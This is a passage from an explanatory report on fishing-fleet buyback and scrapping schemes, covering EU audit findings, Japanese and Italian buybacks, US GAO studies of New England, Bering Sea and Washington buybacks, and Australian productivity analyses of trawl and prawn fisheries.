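France also overstated its results under the same rules by counting boats it had already accepted for scrapping under earlier schemes. It claimed a reduction of 1,480 GT, or 33 per cent, but those boats accounted for 1,213 GT of it. The auditors put the real effect at 267 GT, or 6 per cent.

### Denmark's reduction without scrapping aid

Denmark's wider fleet shrank from 107,578 GT in 2003 to 78,821 GT in 2009, a fall of 27 per cent, mostly without scrapping aid. By 2010 the fall had reached 34 per cent. By comparison, the twelve countries that made up the EU in 1992 took sixteen years to achieve a similar reduction of 29 per cent.

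Denmark had introduced transferable quotas for most of its fleet, so owners who wanted to leave fishing could sell to other owners instead of to the government. Danish officials reported that the fleet was by then largely in balance with the available fish.

The transferable quotas were probably an important cause of the fall, but how much of it they explain can't be determined from the figures. Owners across Europe were also leaving because of fuel costs, poor stocks and mergers, and the auditors had no similar Danish fleet without transferable quotas to compare. They also cautioned that Denmark's fisheries differ from those elsewhere in the EU, where boats catch many species together. The Commission was more optimistic, and pointed to New Zealand, Iceland and Australia as evidence that transferable quotas can work in mixed fisheries.

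Unpaid reductions are also legally easier to reverse. When a boat leaves the fleet without aid, the country's capacity ceiling stays the same, so another boat can replace its tonnage, although transferable quotas give owners less reason to replace it.

### The case for scrapping

The Commission agreed with most of the auditors' findings, as Agence Europe's *Measures to reduce fleet overcapacity have failed* (2011) reported. Its main objection was that the fund also aimed to make fishing businesses more competitive, which the Commission considered as important as matching the fleet to the available fish. A scheme could therefore be legitimate if it raised profits without helping a particular stock. The Commission also said that national governments were responsible for choosing the boats, and that the fund was too small to solve overcapacity alone.

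In July 2011 the European Commission had already proposed making transferable fishing rights the main way to reduce fleets, and was considering an end to aid for scrapping vessels. In a draft response in the Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 12/2011 from the European Court of Auditors* (2012), national governments welcomed the report and noted that talks on reform were under way, but said little about the auditors' criticisms.

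The fishing industry gave scrapping more credit. In January 2011, while the auditors were still at work, the National Federation of Fishermen's Organisations (NFFO), which represents fishermen in England, argued in *Overcapacity* that schemes in the United Kingdom, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and France had made a "substantial, perhaps even pivotal" contribution to reducing fishing and rebuilding stocks. It called their effect on North Sea cod and plaice "inarguable". The full statement, in FiskerForum's *Overcapacity* (2011), also praises Denmark for reaching a similar result with very little public money.

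NFFO's *Fleet Overcapacity* traces the excess of cod boats to the early 1980s, when young cod were unusually plentiful and owners expanded the fleet to catch them, with help from European and national building subsidies. The boats remained after the good years ended. Cod was rebuilding when the federation wrote, and it doubted that this would have begun if Britain and Denmark had not scrapped so many boats.

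This account is plausible, and the auditors' findings do not contradict it. The federation credited large schemes aimed at particular fisheries, whereas the auditors examined projects from 2008 onwards, including an English scheme that removed only 457 GT. But "inarguable" is too strong, because the EU was also cutting cod quotas under recovery plans, and the number of young fish varies a great deal from year to year. To credit the recovery to scrapping, researchers would need to estimate how much the scrapped boats would have fished under those tighter limits.

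### What 126 projects can show

The auditors found enough failures to show that the safeguards were weak, but they did not measure how common the failures were. Their 126 projects covered about 9 per cent of what the fund had spent on adapting fleets by the end of 2010. They did not present the projects as a random sample or estimate an error rate for the whole programme. Even if they had chosen the thirty French, Spanish and British projects at random, finding five idle boats would be consistent with a true share of idle boats between about 7 and 34 per cent.

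Whether a payment broke the rules is also a separate question from whether it wasted money. The burnt-out Spanish boat passed the activity test, but the payment for it may still have been wasted. The English boat with the dead engine failed the seaworthiness test, but the payment may have removed a boat that would have fished, because its owner might otherwise have bought a new engine.

Leakage is harder still to find in a project file. The file can show that a boat was scrapped and how much its owner received, but not whether the owners who stayed bought bigger engines because they had fewer competitors, or whether an idle boat in the next harbour started fishing again. The Danish scheme was unusual in leaving a record, because its rules required owners to reinvest.

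The auditors could not tell from the annual fleet reports of France, Poland, Portugal and Spain whether each country's fleet matched the fish available to it. Nobody had formally assessed the EU's overcapacity since 1995, when the estimate was 40 per cent. The Commission explained that this figure rested on an assumption that fishing effort needed to fall by 40 per cent and capacity by the same proportion.

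### Buybacks of shared stocks

An audit of one country's payments can also miss what boats under other flags do. Squires and colleagues identified only two buybacks in fisheries that several nations share. One was Italy's buyout of boats that caught Mediterranean swordfish with driftnets, which also kill dolphins and turtles. The other covered large longline boats, which use lines with many baited hooks to catch tuna for the sashimi market.

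Italy offered money to crews as well as boat owners. Crew members could take a retirement allowance if they gave up fishing, or a conversion allowance if they moved to other gear or another trade. Italy could restrict its own boats but had no power over other countries' boats fishing the same swordfish stock. Squires and colleagues give no figures for how far those fleets expanded after the buyout, so the size of this spillover is unknown.

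The scheme also leaked within Italy. According to Saving Seafood, Oceana reported that boat owners in the port of Bagnara Calabra had collected large subsidies to convert and then continued to use illegal driftnets. Pew Charitable Trusts (2011) recorded that EU inspectors visited the island of Ponza and nine ports in southern Italy in mid-2011 and saw driftnets on boats in all of them, most of the nets apparently over the legal length. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FIFG 2000-2006 Shadow Evaluation Italy* found that Italy made no attempt to recover EU fisheries grants from owners who broke the rules.

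The longline buyback began in 1999, when Japan promised to scrap 132 of its 660 large distant-water boats. IATTC's *Fleet Reduction Programs for Asian Large-Scale Tuna Longliners*, a presentation from the body that manages tuna in the eastern Pacific, describes how it worked. Japan paid an average of about $2.4 million a boat, and only after checking that the owner had scrapped it. The programme was voluntary, but Japan could have forced owners to take part if too few had volunteered. The Japan Fisheries Association confirmed that all 132 boats were scrapped, with the loss of 1,300 fishing jobs, and called on other countries to make similar cuts.

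Japan and Taiwan then targeted boats that Taiwanese owners had registered in other countries to escape fishing limits. They planned to scrap 62 in three years but scrapped 39, and another 4 sank. The price fell from $800,000 a boat to $500,000 and then $200,000, which gave owners a reason to sell early. A Japanese government loan paid for the scrapping, and Japanese and Taiwanese boat owners had to repay it through annual fees and charges on their landings. Another 69 boats kept operating legally by registering in Vanuatu or the Seychelles. Taiwan later brought many of its owners' boats back under its own flag and scrapped 183 between 2005 and 2007, compared with the 120 it had planned for 2005 and 2006, according to World Fishing's *Taiwan to scrap longliners*.

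The number of Japanese and Taiwanese boats on the industry's register fell by about a quarter between late 2001 and early 2007. Squires and colleagues judge that the longline buyback did better than Italy's, although some countries outside the buyback expanded their fleets. Boat owners complained that trading companies had exported second-hand boats, adding capacity elsewhere, and that the boats chosen for scrapping were generally old and inefficient.

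The longline scheme had two advantages over Italy's. It included the owners of many boats that could have expanded in Japan's place, and Japan controlled the main market for their catch, so a longliner that couldn't sell sashimi tuna there would have struggled to make a profit. Komatsu describes how the Atlantic tuna commission recommended import bans against certain countries and listed 345 boats that posed a particular threat to its rules. Italy had no comparable power over foreign swordfish boats.

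Even so, Japan turned to buybacks again in 2009, after international catch limits tightened. It planned to remove 50 to 80 of its remaining 390 long-range tuna boats, according to The Japan Times' *Catch curbs set to cut tuna fleet by up to 20* (2009), and offered up to ¥100 million for each boat scrapped.

### Scrapping aid since 2013

The EU's 2013 reform left transferable fishing rights optional. The regulation for its next fisheries fund, covering 2014 to 2020, allowed scrapping aid only until the end of 2017. The aid was limited to parts of the fleet that a country had identified as too large for the available fish. To qualify, a boat had to have fished at least 90 days in each of the previous two calendar years. An owner who took the money could not register another fishing vessel for five years.

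These conditions would have excluded the French boat that was idle throughout 2007, but might not have excluded the Spanish one, which had fished for much of that year before it burned. The five-year ban would have blocked the Danish practice of scrapping one boat and registering another, but it did not stop other owners from upgrading theirs.

The EU later reopened scrapping aid for the western Mediterranean in 2019 and for parts of the Baltic in 2020, as it imposed severe limits on fishing there. The regulation for the 2021–2027 fund made scrapping aid generally available again, with similar tests for activity and overcapacity and the same five-year ban. It also lets owners convert a boat to a use other than commercial fishing instead of scrapping it.

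The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom after Brexit moved part of the EU's fishing quota to British boats. Ireland, France and the Netherlands used the EU's Brexit Adjustment Reserve to pay owners for another round of vessel scrapping. Because these fleets lost quota at about the same time as they lost boats, a fall in their catches would be poor evidence that the scrapping had worked.

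## US permit records and the survey of sellers

Leakage is easier to find in American records than in the European auditors' project files, because American officials track who holds a permit and how much each boat lands. They can count the boats that become active after a buyback. GAO used such records in its June 2000 study of three buybacks, and also phoned New England sellers to ask what they had done since selling.

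| | New England groundfish | Bering Sea pollock | Washington salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1995–98 | 1998 | 1995–96 and 1998 |
| Bought | 79 boats and their permits | 9 factory trawlers and their permits | 827 permits, no boats |
| Cost | $24.4 million | $90.2 million | $14 million |
| Sellers' share of the catch | 19% | 10% | 24%, then 14% |
| Rule against new or idle boats | None | New factory trawlers barred | None |

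### Buying New England's busier boats

New England groundfish are cod, haddock, flounder and other fish that live near the sea floor. The fleet that catches them grew quickly after the United States took control of the waters out to 200 miles and pushed out foreign boats. Kitts and Thunberg (1998), in *Description and Impacts of Northeast Groundfish Fishery Buyout Programs*, found that an average of 581 boats a year landed groundfish in Maine, Massachusetts and Rhode Island between 1965 and 1973, and that 1,185 did in 1980. Federal loan guarantees and tax breaks had encouraged boat building. Managers did not cap the number of permits until 1994, and then only partly. By that time, several stocks were at or near record lows.

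Kitts and Thunberg worked for the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the federal agency that regulates offshore fishing and ran the buyback. The agency bought 11 boats in a pilot and 68 more by May 1998. A boat qualified only if it could still fish under its own power and had earned at least 65 per cent of its fishing revenue from groundfish in three of the four years from 1991 to 1994. Officials ranked the bids relative to each boat's average yearly groundfish revenue. The average winning bid was about $309,000, a little less than a year's groundfish revenue. Sellers also gave up 463 permits for other federal fisheries.

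These rules seem to have kept out the worst boats. In 1996, 871 permit holders landed more than 1,000 pounds of groundfish. The 79 boats equalled about 9 per cent of that number but accounted for 19 per cent of the catch. They had used 73 per cent of the fishing days their permits allowed, compared with 21 per cent for the whole fleet. This is the opposite of adverse selection, but the auction can't explain all of it, because the revenue test had excluded idle boats before the bidding began.

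Walden, Kirkley and Kitts (2003), in *A Limited Economic Assessment of the Northeast Groundfish Fishery Buyout Program*, calculated that NMFS could have bought more boats and more capacity for the same money if it had selected boats by estimated capacity. But this method might also have favoured boats that fished less.

### The permits left behind

The 79 boats held less than 5 per cent of the fishery's 1,763 commercial permits. Another 691 permit holders had landed no groundfish in 1996 and did not have to fish to keep their permits.

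Managers also limited fishing time by allowing most limited-access permits a set number of days at sea each year. In 1996 the fleet used 52,508 of its 248,988 allowed days. The boats in the buyback had used 8,831 days, and the fleet's unused days were about 22 times that number. The buyback removed 16.8 per cent of the days used but only 4.9 per cent of the days allowed.

Kitts and Thunberg grouped the remaining boats by what they did in the year starting in May 1997. Their count is larger than GAO's because it includes holders of open-access permits, which came with no fishing days but allowed limited catches.

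| Activity in the year from May 1997 | Boats | Groundfish days allowed | Groundfish days used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded landings | 1,592 | 29,158 | 0 |
| Landed only other kinds of fish | 826 | 27,835 | 0 |
| Landed groundfish, used up to half their days | 936 | 54,901 | 9,735 |
| Landed groundfish, used more than half their days | 421 | 41,371 | 33,723 |

Some boats in the first row were out of order or no longer existed, although an owner could move a lost boat's permit to another hull. The boats in the second row were already at sea and could switch to groundfish fairly easily. The part-time boats in the third row had the most room to expand, with about 45,000 unused days. If they had doubled their fishing after the buyback, a count of newly active boats would not have shown the increase.

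### Active and potential capacity

GAO found that 62 previously inactive boats had begun catching groundfish since 1996. Its two measures of their importance gave very different results.

One measure was catch, which GAO called active capacity. The 62 newcomers landed about 1.5 million pounds of groundfish in the 1998 fishing year, replacing about 10 per cent of the roughly 15 million pounds that the 79 boats in the buyback had landed in 1996.

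The other measure was potential capacity, which NMFS economists estimated from each boat's length, tonnage and engine power. The 62 newcomers together had over two-thirds of the capacity of the 79 boats sold. The average newcomer therefore had about 85 per cent of the capacity of the average boat sold, but caught about an eighth as much.

The two-thirds figure describes how much of the buyback the newcomers might undo if they fished as hard as the boats they replaced. Much less had actually been undone by 1998. GAO's summary and its May 2001 testimony to Congress gave only the two-thirds figure, so a reader could easily conclude that two-thirds of the buyback had already been undone.

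The newcomers probably couldn't have fished quite that hard under the rules of the time. Most limited-access permits allowed 88 days a year, while the boats sold had used an average of 112. If all the newcomers had 88-day permits, used every day and caught fish in proportion to their size and power, they would have replaced a little over half the capacity removed. GAO expected them to fish more as stocks recovered. Across the fleet, permit holders used 28 per cent of their days in 1997 and about 36 per cent in 2000, so unused fishing time was slowly coming back into use.

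It is unclear how much of this the buyback caused, because boats enter and leave a fishery every year for many reasons. Between 1965 and 1973, when the fleet was much smaller and anyone could join, about 50 boats a year appeared in the three states' landing records for the first time. GAO did not estimate how many idle boats would have started fishing between 1996 and 1998 without a buyback. If most of the 62 would have started anyway, their catch isn't leakage.

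The permit totals also don't show what would have happened without the buyback. The number of permit holders landing more than 1,000 pounds fell by only 22, from 871 in 1996 to 849 in 1999, although NMFS had bought 68 active boats in the main round. The number might otherwise have risen, or tighter rules might have lowered it anyway.

### What the sellers did next

NMFS let sellers return to the fishery if they bought another boat that already had a permit. Between January and March 2000, GAO interviewed 54 of the 73 sellers. Of these, 26 said they were landing groundfish, and many of them had never left the fishery because they owned other boats. Of the rest, 13 worked outside fishing, nine mainly fished for lobster and only six had retired.

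Of the 26 returning sellers, 17 said they were fishing for groundfish less than before the buyback, four about the same and four more, while one did not answer. Managers had also cut fishing time, so some of the 17 might have been fishing less even if they had kept their old boats.

Nine sellers had used buyback money to buy a boat for groundfishing. NMFS records confirmed that eight of these boats were landing groundfish in 1998. The eight landed 0.8 million pounds under their previous owners in 1996 and 1.5 million under the sellers in 1998. The 1998 landings averaged about 190,000 pounds per boat, almost exactly what the average boat in the buyback had caught. GAO counted only the increase, which equalled about 5 per cent of the catch the buyback had removed. It added this to the 10 per cent from the newly active boats, for a total of 15 per cent.

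The Commerce Department, which oversees NMFS, objected that no capacity had been added because the sellers had bought existing boats. GAO replied that the boats were catching more than before, and that some sellers had spent buyback money on better gear. GAO has the stronger argument, since an active owner can fish more with a lightly used boat without changing the number of boats. But two years of catches aren't enough to prove that the change of owner caused the whole increase.

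The 5 per cent probably understates what all the sellers brought back, because it leaves out the 19 whom GAO did not interview and any extra fishing by sellers using other boats they already owned. If those 19 behaved like the others, the figure would be about 6 per cent. The share of sellers still fishing for groundfish is less certain, and could be anywhere from 36 to 62 per cent depending on what the 19 were doing.

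GAO also warned that sellers moving to lobster could worsen overfishing of lobster. This spillover may have been small. Of the 79 boats sold, 71 had held lobster permits and 45 had landed lobster between 1994 and 1996, so some of the nine sellers may already have fished for lobster and then done more of it. The buyback also cancelled the federal lobster permits of the boats it bought. GAO did not measure how much lobster the nine caught before and after, so it could not tell whether total lobster fishing rose.

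When asked why they had sold, 40 of the 54 sellers mentioned increasingly restrictive regulations, and only two said it was because they were retiring. This suggests that the buyback did not mainly pay people who were about to stop work, although an owner discouraged by the rules might also have left without payment. The sellers answered from memory, some of them years later, and they were speaking to government auditors about government money.

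### Pollock and the end of a race

Congress designed the Bering Sea pollock buyback very differently. The American Fisheries Act of 1998 required NMFS to buy 9 of the 30 factory trawlers, large ships that process their catch on board. Taxpayers provided $15.2 million, and the remaining fishermen took on a 30-year loan for the other $75 million. Eight of the nine ships were scrapped, and the law barred the ninth from ever fishing in US waters.

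The Act allowed new factory trawlers only as replacements for existing ones. It also encouraged the owners of the 21 remaining trawlers to form a cooperative, which received an allocation of pollock and divided it among its members. This ended the race for fish much as ITQs do.

The members left four of their 21 ships idle in the 1999 season and still caught their full allocation. The fleet had therefore been too large even after the buyback, and the owners idled part of the surplus themselves once they stopped racing for fish. Profits rose and the season grew longer. The four idle ships were latent capacity, but their owners had little reason to send them out.

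This fits the prediction that reinvestment depends on the race for fish. But the evidence covers a single season, and GAO could not separate the effects of closing entry, buying ships and making the cooperative possible, because Congress did all three at the same time. NMFS officials thought that having fewer ships had made the cooperative easier to form. Any comparison with New England groundfish is also limited, because the pollock fishery had 30 large ships whose owners could negotiate with one another, while New England had well over a thousand permit holders catching many species.

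### Salmon permits that stayed unused

Washington State bought salmon permits but let sellers keep their boats. It barred some sellers from the state's salmon fishery for ten years, but did not stop other people from using idle permits. Going by GAO's account of New England, fishing should then have gradually increased again. It had not increased by 1998, because salmon had become less worth catching. The catch fell by 40 per cent between 1994 and 1998, and international demand weakened.

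The number of permits fell from 2,476 to about 1,530 over the same period. GAO attributed about 770 of the departures to the buybacks. About 180 other permit holders, or roughly one in ten of those who did not sell to the state, left without payment. Sellers were presumably more eager to leave, so the share of them who would have left anyway was probably higher, and some of the money must have bought permits that would have been given up without it.

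Of the permits that remained in 1998, 892 had no recorded catch, compared with 485 in 1994. GAO warned that the holders of these permits might return to fishing if salmon stocks and prices recovered. The lack of leakage so far is therefore weak evidence of how well the buyback would hold in better years.

Many sellers were still fishing elsewhere. State officials in Oregon and Alaska found 229 of them in their states' 1998 catch records. Those in Oregon had increased their salmon catch by more than 70 per cent since 1994, while those in Alaska caught less salmon but more than three times as much other fish. Some of this would have happened without the buyback, because many Washington fishermen already worked in several states. In a state survey in January 2000, almost a third of the 693 salmon permit holders who replied also held permits from Alaska, Oregon or California.

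### Paying for unused permits in New England

GAO advised NMFS to stop sellers from returning to overcrowded fisheries, restrict idle permits and reduce the incentive to race for fish. In the *Statement of William T. Hogarth* (2001), Hogarth, then acting head of NMFS, accepted most of GAO's findings but pointed out that changing how a fishery works can be slow and politically contentious. The New England money also came through disaster-relief laws, which lacked the safeguards Congress had attached to ordinary buybacks to keep capacity from returning.

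Congress provided another $10 million in 2000, and this time the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) bought only permits. *Northeast Multispecies Fishery; Fishing Capacity Reduction Program* (NMFS, 2001) describes how officials ranked the bids. They estimated how much each permitted boat could catch in a day, multiplied this by the number of days it was allowed to fish each year, and divided the owner's bid by the result. Suppose two permits each allowed 88 days, and one owner asked $40,000 for an estimated 2,000 pounds a day while the other asked $30,000 for 1,000 pounds. The first permit would cost about 23 cents per pound of yearly capacity and the second 34 cents, so the first would rank higher, even if nobody had fished with it for years.

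NMFS had considered giving more weight to recently used permits, but said it couldn't reliably predict which idle ones would be used again. It assumed that, over a long enough period, all were about equally likely to be. It also feared that rewarding recent use would prompt people to start fishing to protect the value of their permits. Some fishermen added that people should not be penalized for having avoided groundfish while stocks were low, as officials had encouraged them to do.

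The agency again refused to bar sellers from returning. It aimed to remove permits rather than people, and it thought a ban would be extremely difficult to enforce. A seller who wanted to return would need to buy one of the remaining limited-access permits.

NMFS received 501 bids and bought 245 permits at an average of about $40,000, according to Boston University's *New England Fishermen to See Federal Funds in Form of Boat/Permit Buyback*. If each permit carried the standard 88 days, the purchase removed about 21,600 days of permitted fishing. The first buyback had removed 12,083 days at two and a half times the cost. But people had been using most of the days removed by the first buyback, whereas NMFS expected most of the new sellers to have already left groundfishing. The permit purchase was therefore a cheap way to guard against future fishing, but it probably had little immediate effect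 on the catch.

### Cutting unused days without paying

While NMFS was planning this purchase, regional managers were working on rules, called Amendment 13, that might restrict or cancel idle permits without compensation. Some fishermen asked NMFS to wait, since it made little sense to buy permits that might soon be worthless. NMFS replied that Congress had told it to act promptly. *A Recipe for Disaster* (Fishermen's Voice, 2001) also quotes a critic who thought selling permits would be "tragic" for the future of Maine's fishing communities.

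Soon afterwards, in August 2002, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) limited each boat to the most days it had used in any year from 1996 to 2000, minus 20 per cent, under a court-ordered settlement. A boat that had used all 88 days kept about 70, while one that had been idle throughout lost most or all of its allowance. In 2004, Amendment 13 again based fishing days on past participation and then reduced them (NMFS, *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions*, 2004).

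The 2002 rule based days on fishing in earlier years, so nobody could gain more days by rushing out to fish once it took effect. Like a control date, this avoided the problem NMFS had feared.

With hindsight, much of the $10 million may have paid for days that the government would soon have removed without compensation, which would make that spending deadweight by the test used for idle European boats. The argument for the purchase is that it cancelled the permits permanently, whereas managers can restore days they have cut when stocks recover. The size of that benefit depends on whether owners would have used the restored days, which nobody knew in 2002.

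New England nearly had another buyout in 2015, when officials were considering whether to spend $10 million of federal disaster money on one or shift it to other aid (Horgan 2015, *New England Federal Fisheries Aid May Leave Out Buybacks and Buyouts*).

### One idle permit for $2.7 million

Later buybacks in Alaska took more care to limit entry, and Holland and colleagues note that all of them came before a move to quotas or cooperatives. In 2005, for example, a buyback in the Bering Sea crab fishery removed 25 boats and 62 licences and permits before the fishery adopted individual quotas. The buyback cost $97 million, which the remaining fishermen were to repay.

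The clearest case of paying for latent capacity involved ships that catch cod and other groundfish on long lines of hooks in the Bering Sea and process them on board. In 2007 their owners borrowed about $35 million from the government to retire three ships and 12 licences and permits. They then asked to buy out one more permit, which had no ship attached to it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines a latent licence in this fishery as one without a ship.

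The owners' cooperative received four offers and accepted one for $2.7 million. It told NMFS that removing the last inactive permit would end uncertainty and help its members fish as a voluntary cooperative, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2012). A voluntary agreement binds only those who join it, so a newcomer with a valid permit could have competed for fish the members had divided among themselves.

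Holland and colleagues date the purchase to 2013, but *Longline Catcher Processor Subsector of the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands*, from NOAA Fisheries (also called NMFS), records that the government paid the seller on 18 December 2012 and began collecting fees from the fleet on 1 January 2013. All 32 owners whose votes arrived in time had approved the fees.

The price was nearly 70 times the average for a New England permit, even though no one was fishing with this one. The price may still have been reasonable. The fishery had only 36 vessel owners, so the loan came to about $75,000 each before interest, and the owners knew better than officials whether someone was likely to use the permit. Because they were spending their own money, they also had a good reason not to pay for a permit that would never have threatened them. But they were buying protection for their own profits, and a catch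 limit already controlled how much fish the fleet could take.

### Federal evaluations after 2000

GAO eventually closed its main recommendation on design as "not implemented", after NMFS said it had no authority to bar sellers from returning. GAO closed its recommendation on evaluation as implemented, largely because NMFS promised to measure the results of any future buybacks it designed. By August 2003, NMFS thought only one buyback was subject to such measurement.

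Before GAO's study, NMFS had produced four annual reports on the New England buyback, as Congress required. In them, the agency concluded that no one could tell how much the buyback had helped the fish, because managers had changed too many rules at once. NMFS regarded the Washington purchases as disaster relief, so it had not evaluated them as capacity reductions.

Federal economists have since studied individual schemes, including Walden and colleagues' work on New England and Holland and colleagues' 2017 study of the Pacific coast buyback. The 2017 study compared the remaining fleet's gains with the cost of its loan, but did not estimate what profits would have been without the buyback. No federal agency appears to have repeated GAO's comparison across fisheries, or to have followed New England's 62 newly active boats long enough to learn how much of their potential capacity they later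 used.

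## Productivity studies of Australian buybacks

GAO counted the fish that newly active boats landed after the American buybacks. It is harder to work out why a boat that stayed in a fishery catches more than before. Its owner may have improved it, there may be more fish, or fewer boats may be competing with it. Economists in Australia have tried to separate these causes by measuring productivity. They have studied a 1997 purchase of south-east trawl licences, a series of buybacks of northern prawn boats since the 1980s, and Securing our Fishing Future, a national package of 2005–06 that bought out more boats in both fisheries.

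### What a productivity index can separate

A productivity index divides a fleet's catch by the boats, fuel, labour and other inputs it uses. *Productivity analysis of key Commonwealth fisheries* (Stephan and Vieira 2013) combines catches of different species using a Fisher index, which weights each species by its price. The index calculates the change in catch between two years twice, once with the earlier year's prices and once with the later year's, and takes the geometric mean of the two results. If every fish doubled in price, revenue from the same catch would double but productivity would not change. ABARES, the government research bureau where both economists worked, compares productivity with the terms of trade (fish prices relative to input costs) to see which drove a change in profit.

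A boat catches more when there are more fish, so a productivity index needs a separate correction for stock size. Economists usually divide the index by an estimate of fish abundance.

Suppose 100 boats land 10,000 tonnes a year. A buyback removes 30 weak boats that landed 65 tonnes each, leaving 70 that landed 115 tonnes each. A few years later, the 70 boats land 130 tonnes each with the same fuel and crew as before. The fleet's catch has fallen by 9 per cent and its inputs by 30 per cent, so productivity is up 30 per cent. About half of this gain came immediately from removing the weak boats, which raised the average catch per boat from 100 to 115 tonnes. If the stock has also grown by 10 per cent, that accounts for most of the rest, leaving less than 3 per cent for everything else, including better electronics and less crowded fishing grounds.

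The index alone would give only the 30 per cent. Economists need records of individual boats to measure the effect of losing the less productive ones, and a reliable stock estimate to measure the effect of having more fish. The stock estimates are often less reliable than the boat records, because scientists infer abundance partly from what boats catch in a day. If owners improve their boats in ways nobody records, scientists can mistake the extra catch for a larger stock.

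Higher productivity lowers costs under a binding catch limit, but without one it may mean the remaining boats are catching fish the buyback was supposed to leave in the sea.

### South East Trawl, 1997

About 100 boats worked the South East Trawl Fishery, which runs from south of Sydney around Tasmania to the edge of South Australia. Limits on boat and engine size, introduced in 1986, did not stop owners from adding capital. In 1992 the government introduced individual transferable quotas for 16 species, expecting some owners to sell their quota and leave, but few did. *Capacity reduction, quota trading and productivity* (Fox, Grafton and colleagues, 2006) gives several reasons. The catch limits for most species were higher than what the fleet caught, so the quotas put little pressure on anyone. Many fishers were angry about their initial share, and some went to court. Trawlers also had few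 profitable uses elsewhere, so owners tended to keep fishing.

In 1997 the government spent about A$4 million to settle the disputes and shrink the fleet. It paid A$2.35 million to 18 fishers to prevent further legal action over quota, and A$1.7 million for the licences of 27 fishers, or about A$63,000 each. Only 14 of these licences were active, so buying them cut the working fleet by 13 per cent, from 108 boats to 94. Most of the sellers were small operators. A quota brokerage opened in the same year, and yearly leasing of quota rose by more than half.

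The other 13 licences, almost half of the total, were latent. A marine scientist interviewed in 2007 also thought that the buyback had removed much latent effort and less active effort than managers had hoped. Buying the idle licences may still have been worthwhile. The price of a boat licence rose from A$60,000 to A$85,000 straight after the buyback, which suggests that someone would have used at least some of the idle ones.

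Fox and colleagues then studied the boats that stayed, using 120 yearly records from 47 boats between 1997 and 2000. They compared each boat's profit with that of one very profitable boat and split the ratio into five parts that multiply together. Productivity is the part that prices and boat size can't explain. Their yearly averages imply the following changes.

| Effect on average profit | 1997 to 1998 | 1997 to 2000 |
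|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +34% | +41% |
| Fish prices | +20% | +81% |
| Fuel prices | +1% | −5% |
| Labour costs | −27% | −41% |
| Boat size | +1% | +9% |
| Profit | +18% | +54% |

By 2000, higher fish prices had contributed more to profits than productivity had. Someone looking only at profits could therefore have credited the buyback with gains that came from higher prices, although Fox and colleagues suggest that easier quota trading may have helped owners land fish that sold well.

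Most of the productivity gain came in the first year, when productivity rose 39 per cent for small boats and 26 per cent for large ones. Later accounts sometimes give 39 per cent as the average for the whole fleet, but the average across all sampled boats was 34 per cent. By 2000 the small boats had nearly doubled their 1997 productivity, while the large ones had fallen 15 per cent below their 1997 level.

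These figures are not adjusted for changes in the fish stock, which shrank by 13 per cent in the first year and 28 per cent by 2000. Dividing by the stock index raises the first-year gain from 34 to about 53 per cent and turns the large boats' 15 per cent loss into an 18 per cent gain. The conclusion that large boats improved lastingly after the buyback therefore depends on how accurately scientists measured the stock.

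Fox and colleagues credit the one-year gain of a third to the buyback and the brokerage together. The departing owners had to sell their quota, which let others buy the mix of species they needed. But the two changes came in the same year, and the study has no comparison fleet. Its data also start in the year of the buyback, so productivity may already have been rising. Only 17 of the 47 boats appear in all four years, and the average size of the surveyed boats rose from 63 to 94 tons, partly because a 670-ton vessel joined the sample. The gain is a lot to attribute to the departure of 14 mostly small boats, and some of it probably came from quota trading or changes in the sample.

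The same data allow a rough estimate of how much of the removed catch the remaining boats replaced. The average surveyed boat landed 6 per cent more fish in 1998 than in 1997, with 12 per cent fewer crew hours. If the surveyed boats and the boats that left were both typical, the remaining 94 boats caught as much as 100 had before, replacing about two-fifths of the catch that the buyback removed. The true share could be very different because the sample changed, but the example shows how a fleet can become more productive while undoing part of a buyback.

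Fox and colleagues accept that the gains might have disappeared after 2000, because most of the catch limits were still too loose to restrain the fleet. The government bought more licences in this fishery in 2006. In 2022 it budgeted another A$24 million for restructuring after setting new quotas, according to FiskerForum's *SETFIA welcomes support for structural adjustment* (2022).

### Northern Prawn and its changing units

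The Northern Prawn Fishery, in Australia's tropical waters, has shrunk through several rounds of buybacks and consolidation. It had 130 active boats in 1998 and 51 in 2007. Its managers have relied on controlling boats, gear and fishing seasons instead of dividing up the catch, so they have had to decide which features of a boat to count.

From the mid-1980s, managers limiting fishing capacity counted a boat's size and engine power but not the length of its headrope, which runs along the top of a trawl net's mouth and determines how wide a strip of seabed the net can sweep. Boat records from 1990 to 2000 show that owners substituted longer nets for the restricted hull and engine capacity. Their boats also became less efficient as the restrictions tightened. The shift does not appear in the tiger prawn season, when average headrope length did not change between 1995 and 2000 and average engine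 power rose by 7 per cent despite the limits on it.

Managers switched to counting headrope length in 2000 and then repeatedly cut the amount each boat could use. By 2006 the average headrope was almost a quarter shorter and the average engine 13 per cent more powerful. These figures come from Pascoe, Coglan and colleagues (2010), in *Impacts of vessel capacity reduction programs on efficiency in fisheries*, a conference paper that became a journal article in 2012. They estimate that a 10 per cent longer headrope raises a boat's catch by about 7 per cent, and a 10 per cent more powerful engine by about 2.5 per cent. On that basis, the bigger engines made up for only about a sixth of the catching power lost to shorter nets. Some of the increase in average engine power came from old boats with small engines leaving the fishery, rather than from a response to the new unit.

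Headrope length was therefore a better measure to count than engine power, but owners could still catch more with each metre. From 2006 managers let boats tow four nets instead of two if they gave up some headrope. Pascoe and colleagues' estimates imply that a boat with four nets caught about 23 per cent more than one with two nets and the same headrope, engine and hours. That gain could have offset a fairly large cut in headrope.

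In 2008 managers gave back some capacity by allowing the fleet a third more headrope for the tiger prawn season. They were trying to maximise the fishery's profit, and the smaller fleet had made the tight limits less necessary. The 2006 buyback had aimed to remove a quarter of the fishery's gear units, and adding a third to the remainder would have fully reversed a cut of that size. The buyback removed more than a quarter, so part of the cut remained.

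### How efficient the remaining prawn boats became

Pascoe and colleagues used weekly logbook records from 164 boats that fished for tiger prawns between 1995 and 2007. They estimated the most each boat could catch given its net, engine, hours at sea and the prawns available, then scored each boat on how close it came, with 1 as the maximum. The average score was 0.736 in 1995–2000 and 0.793 in 2007, after 43 boats had left in the national buyback.

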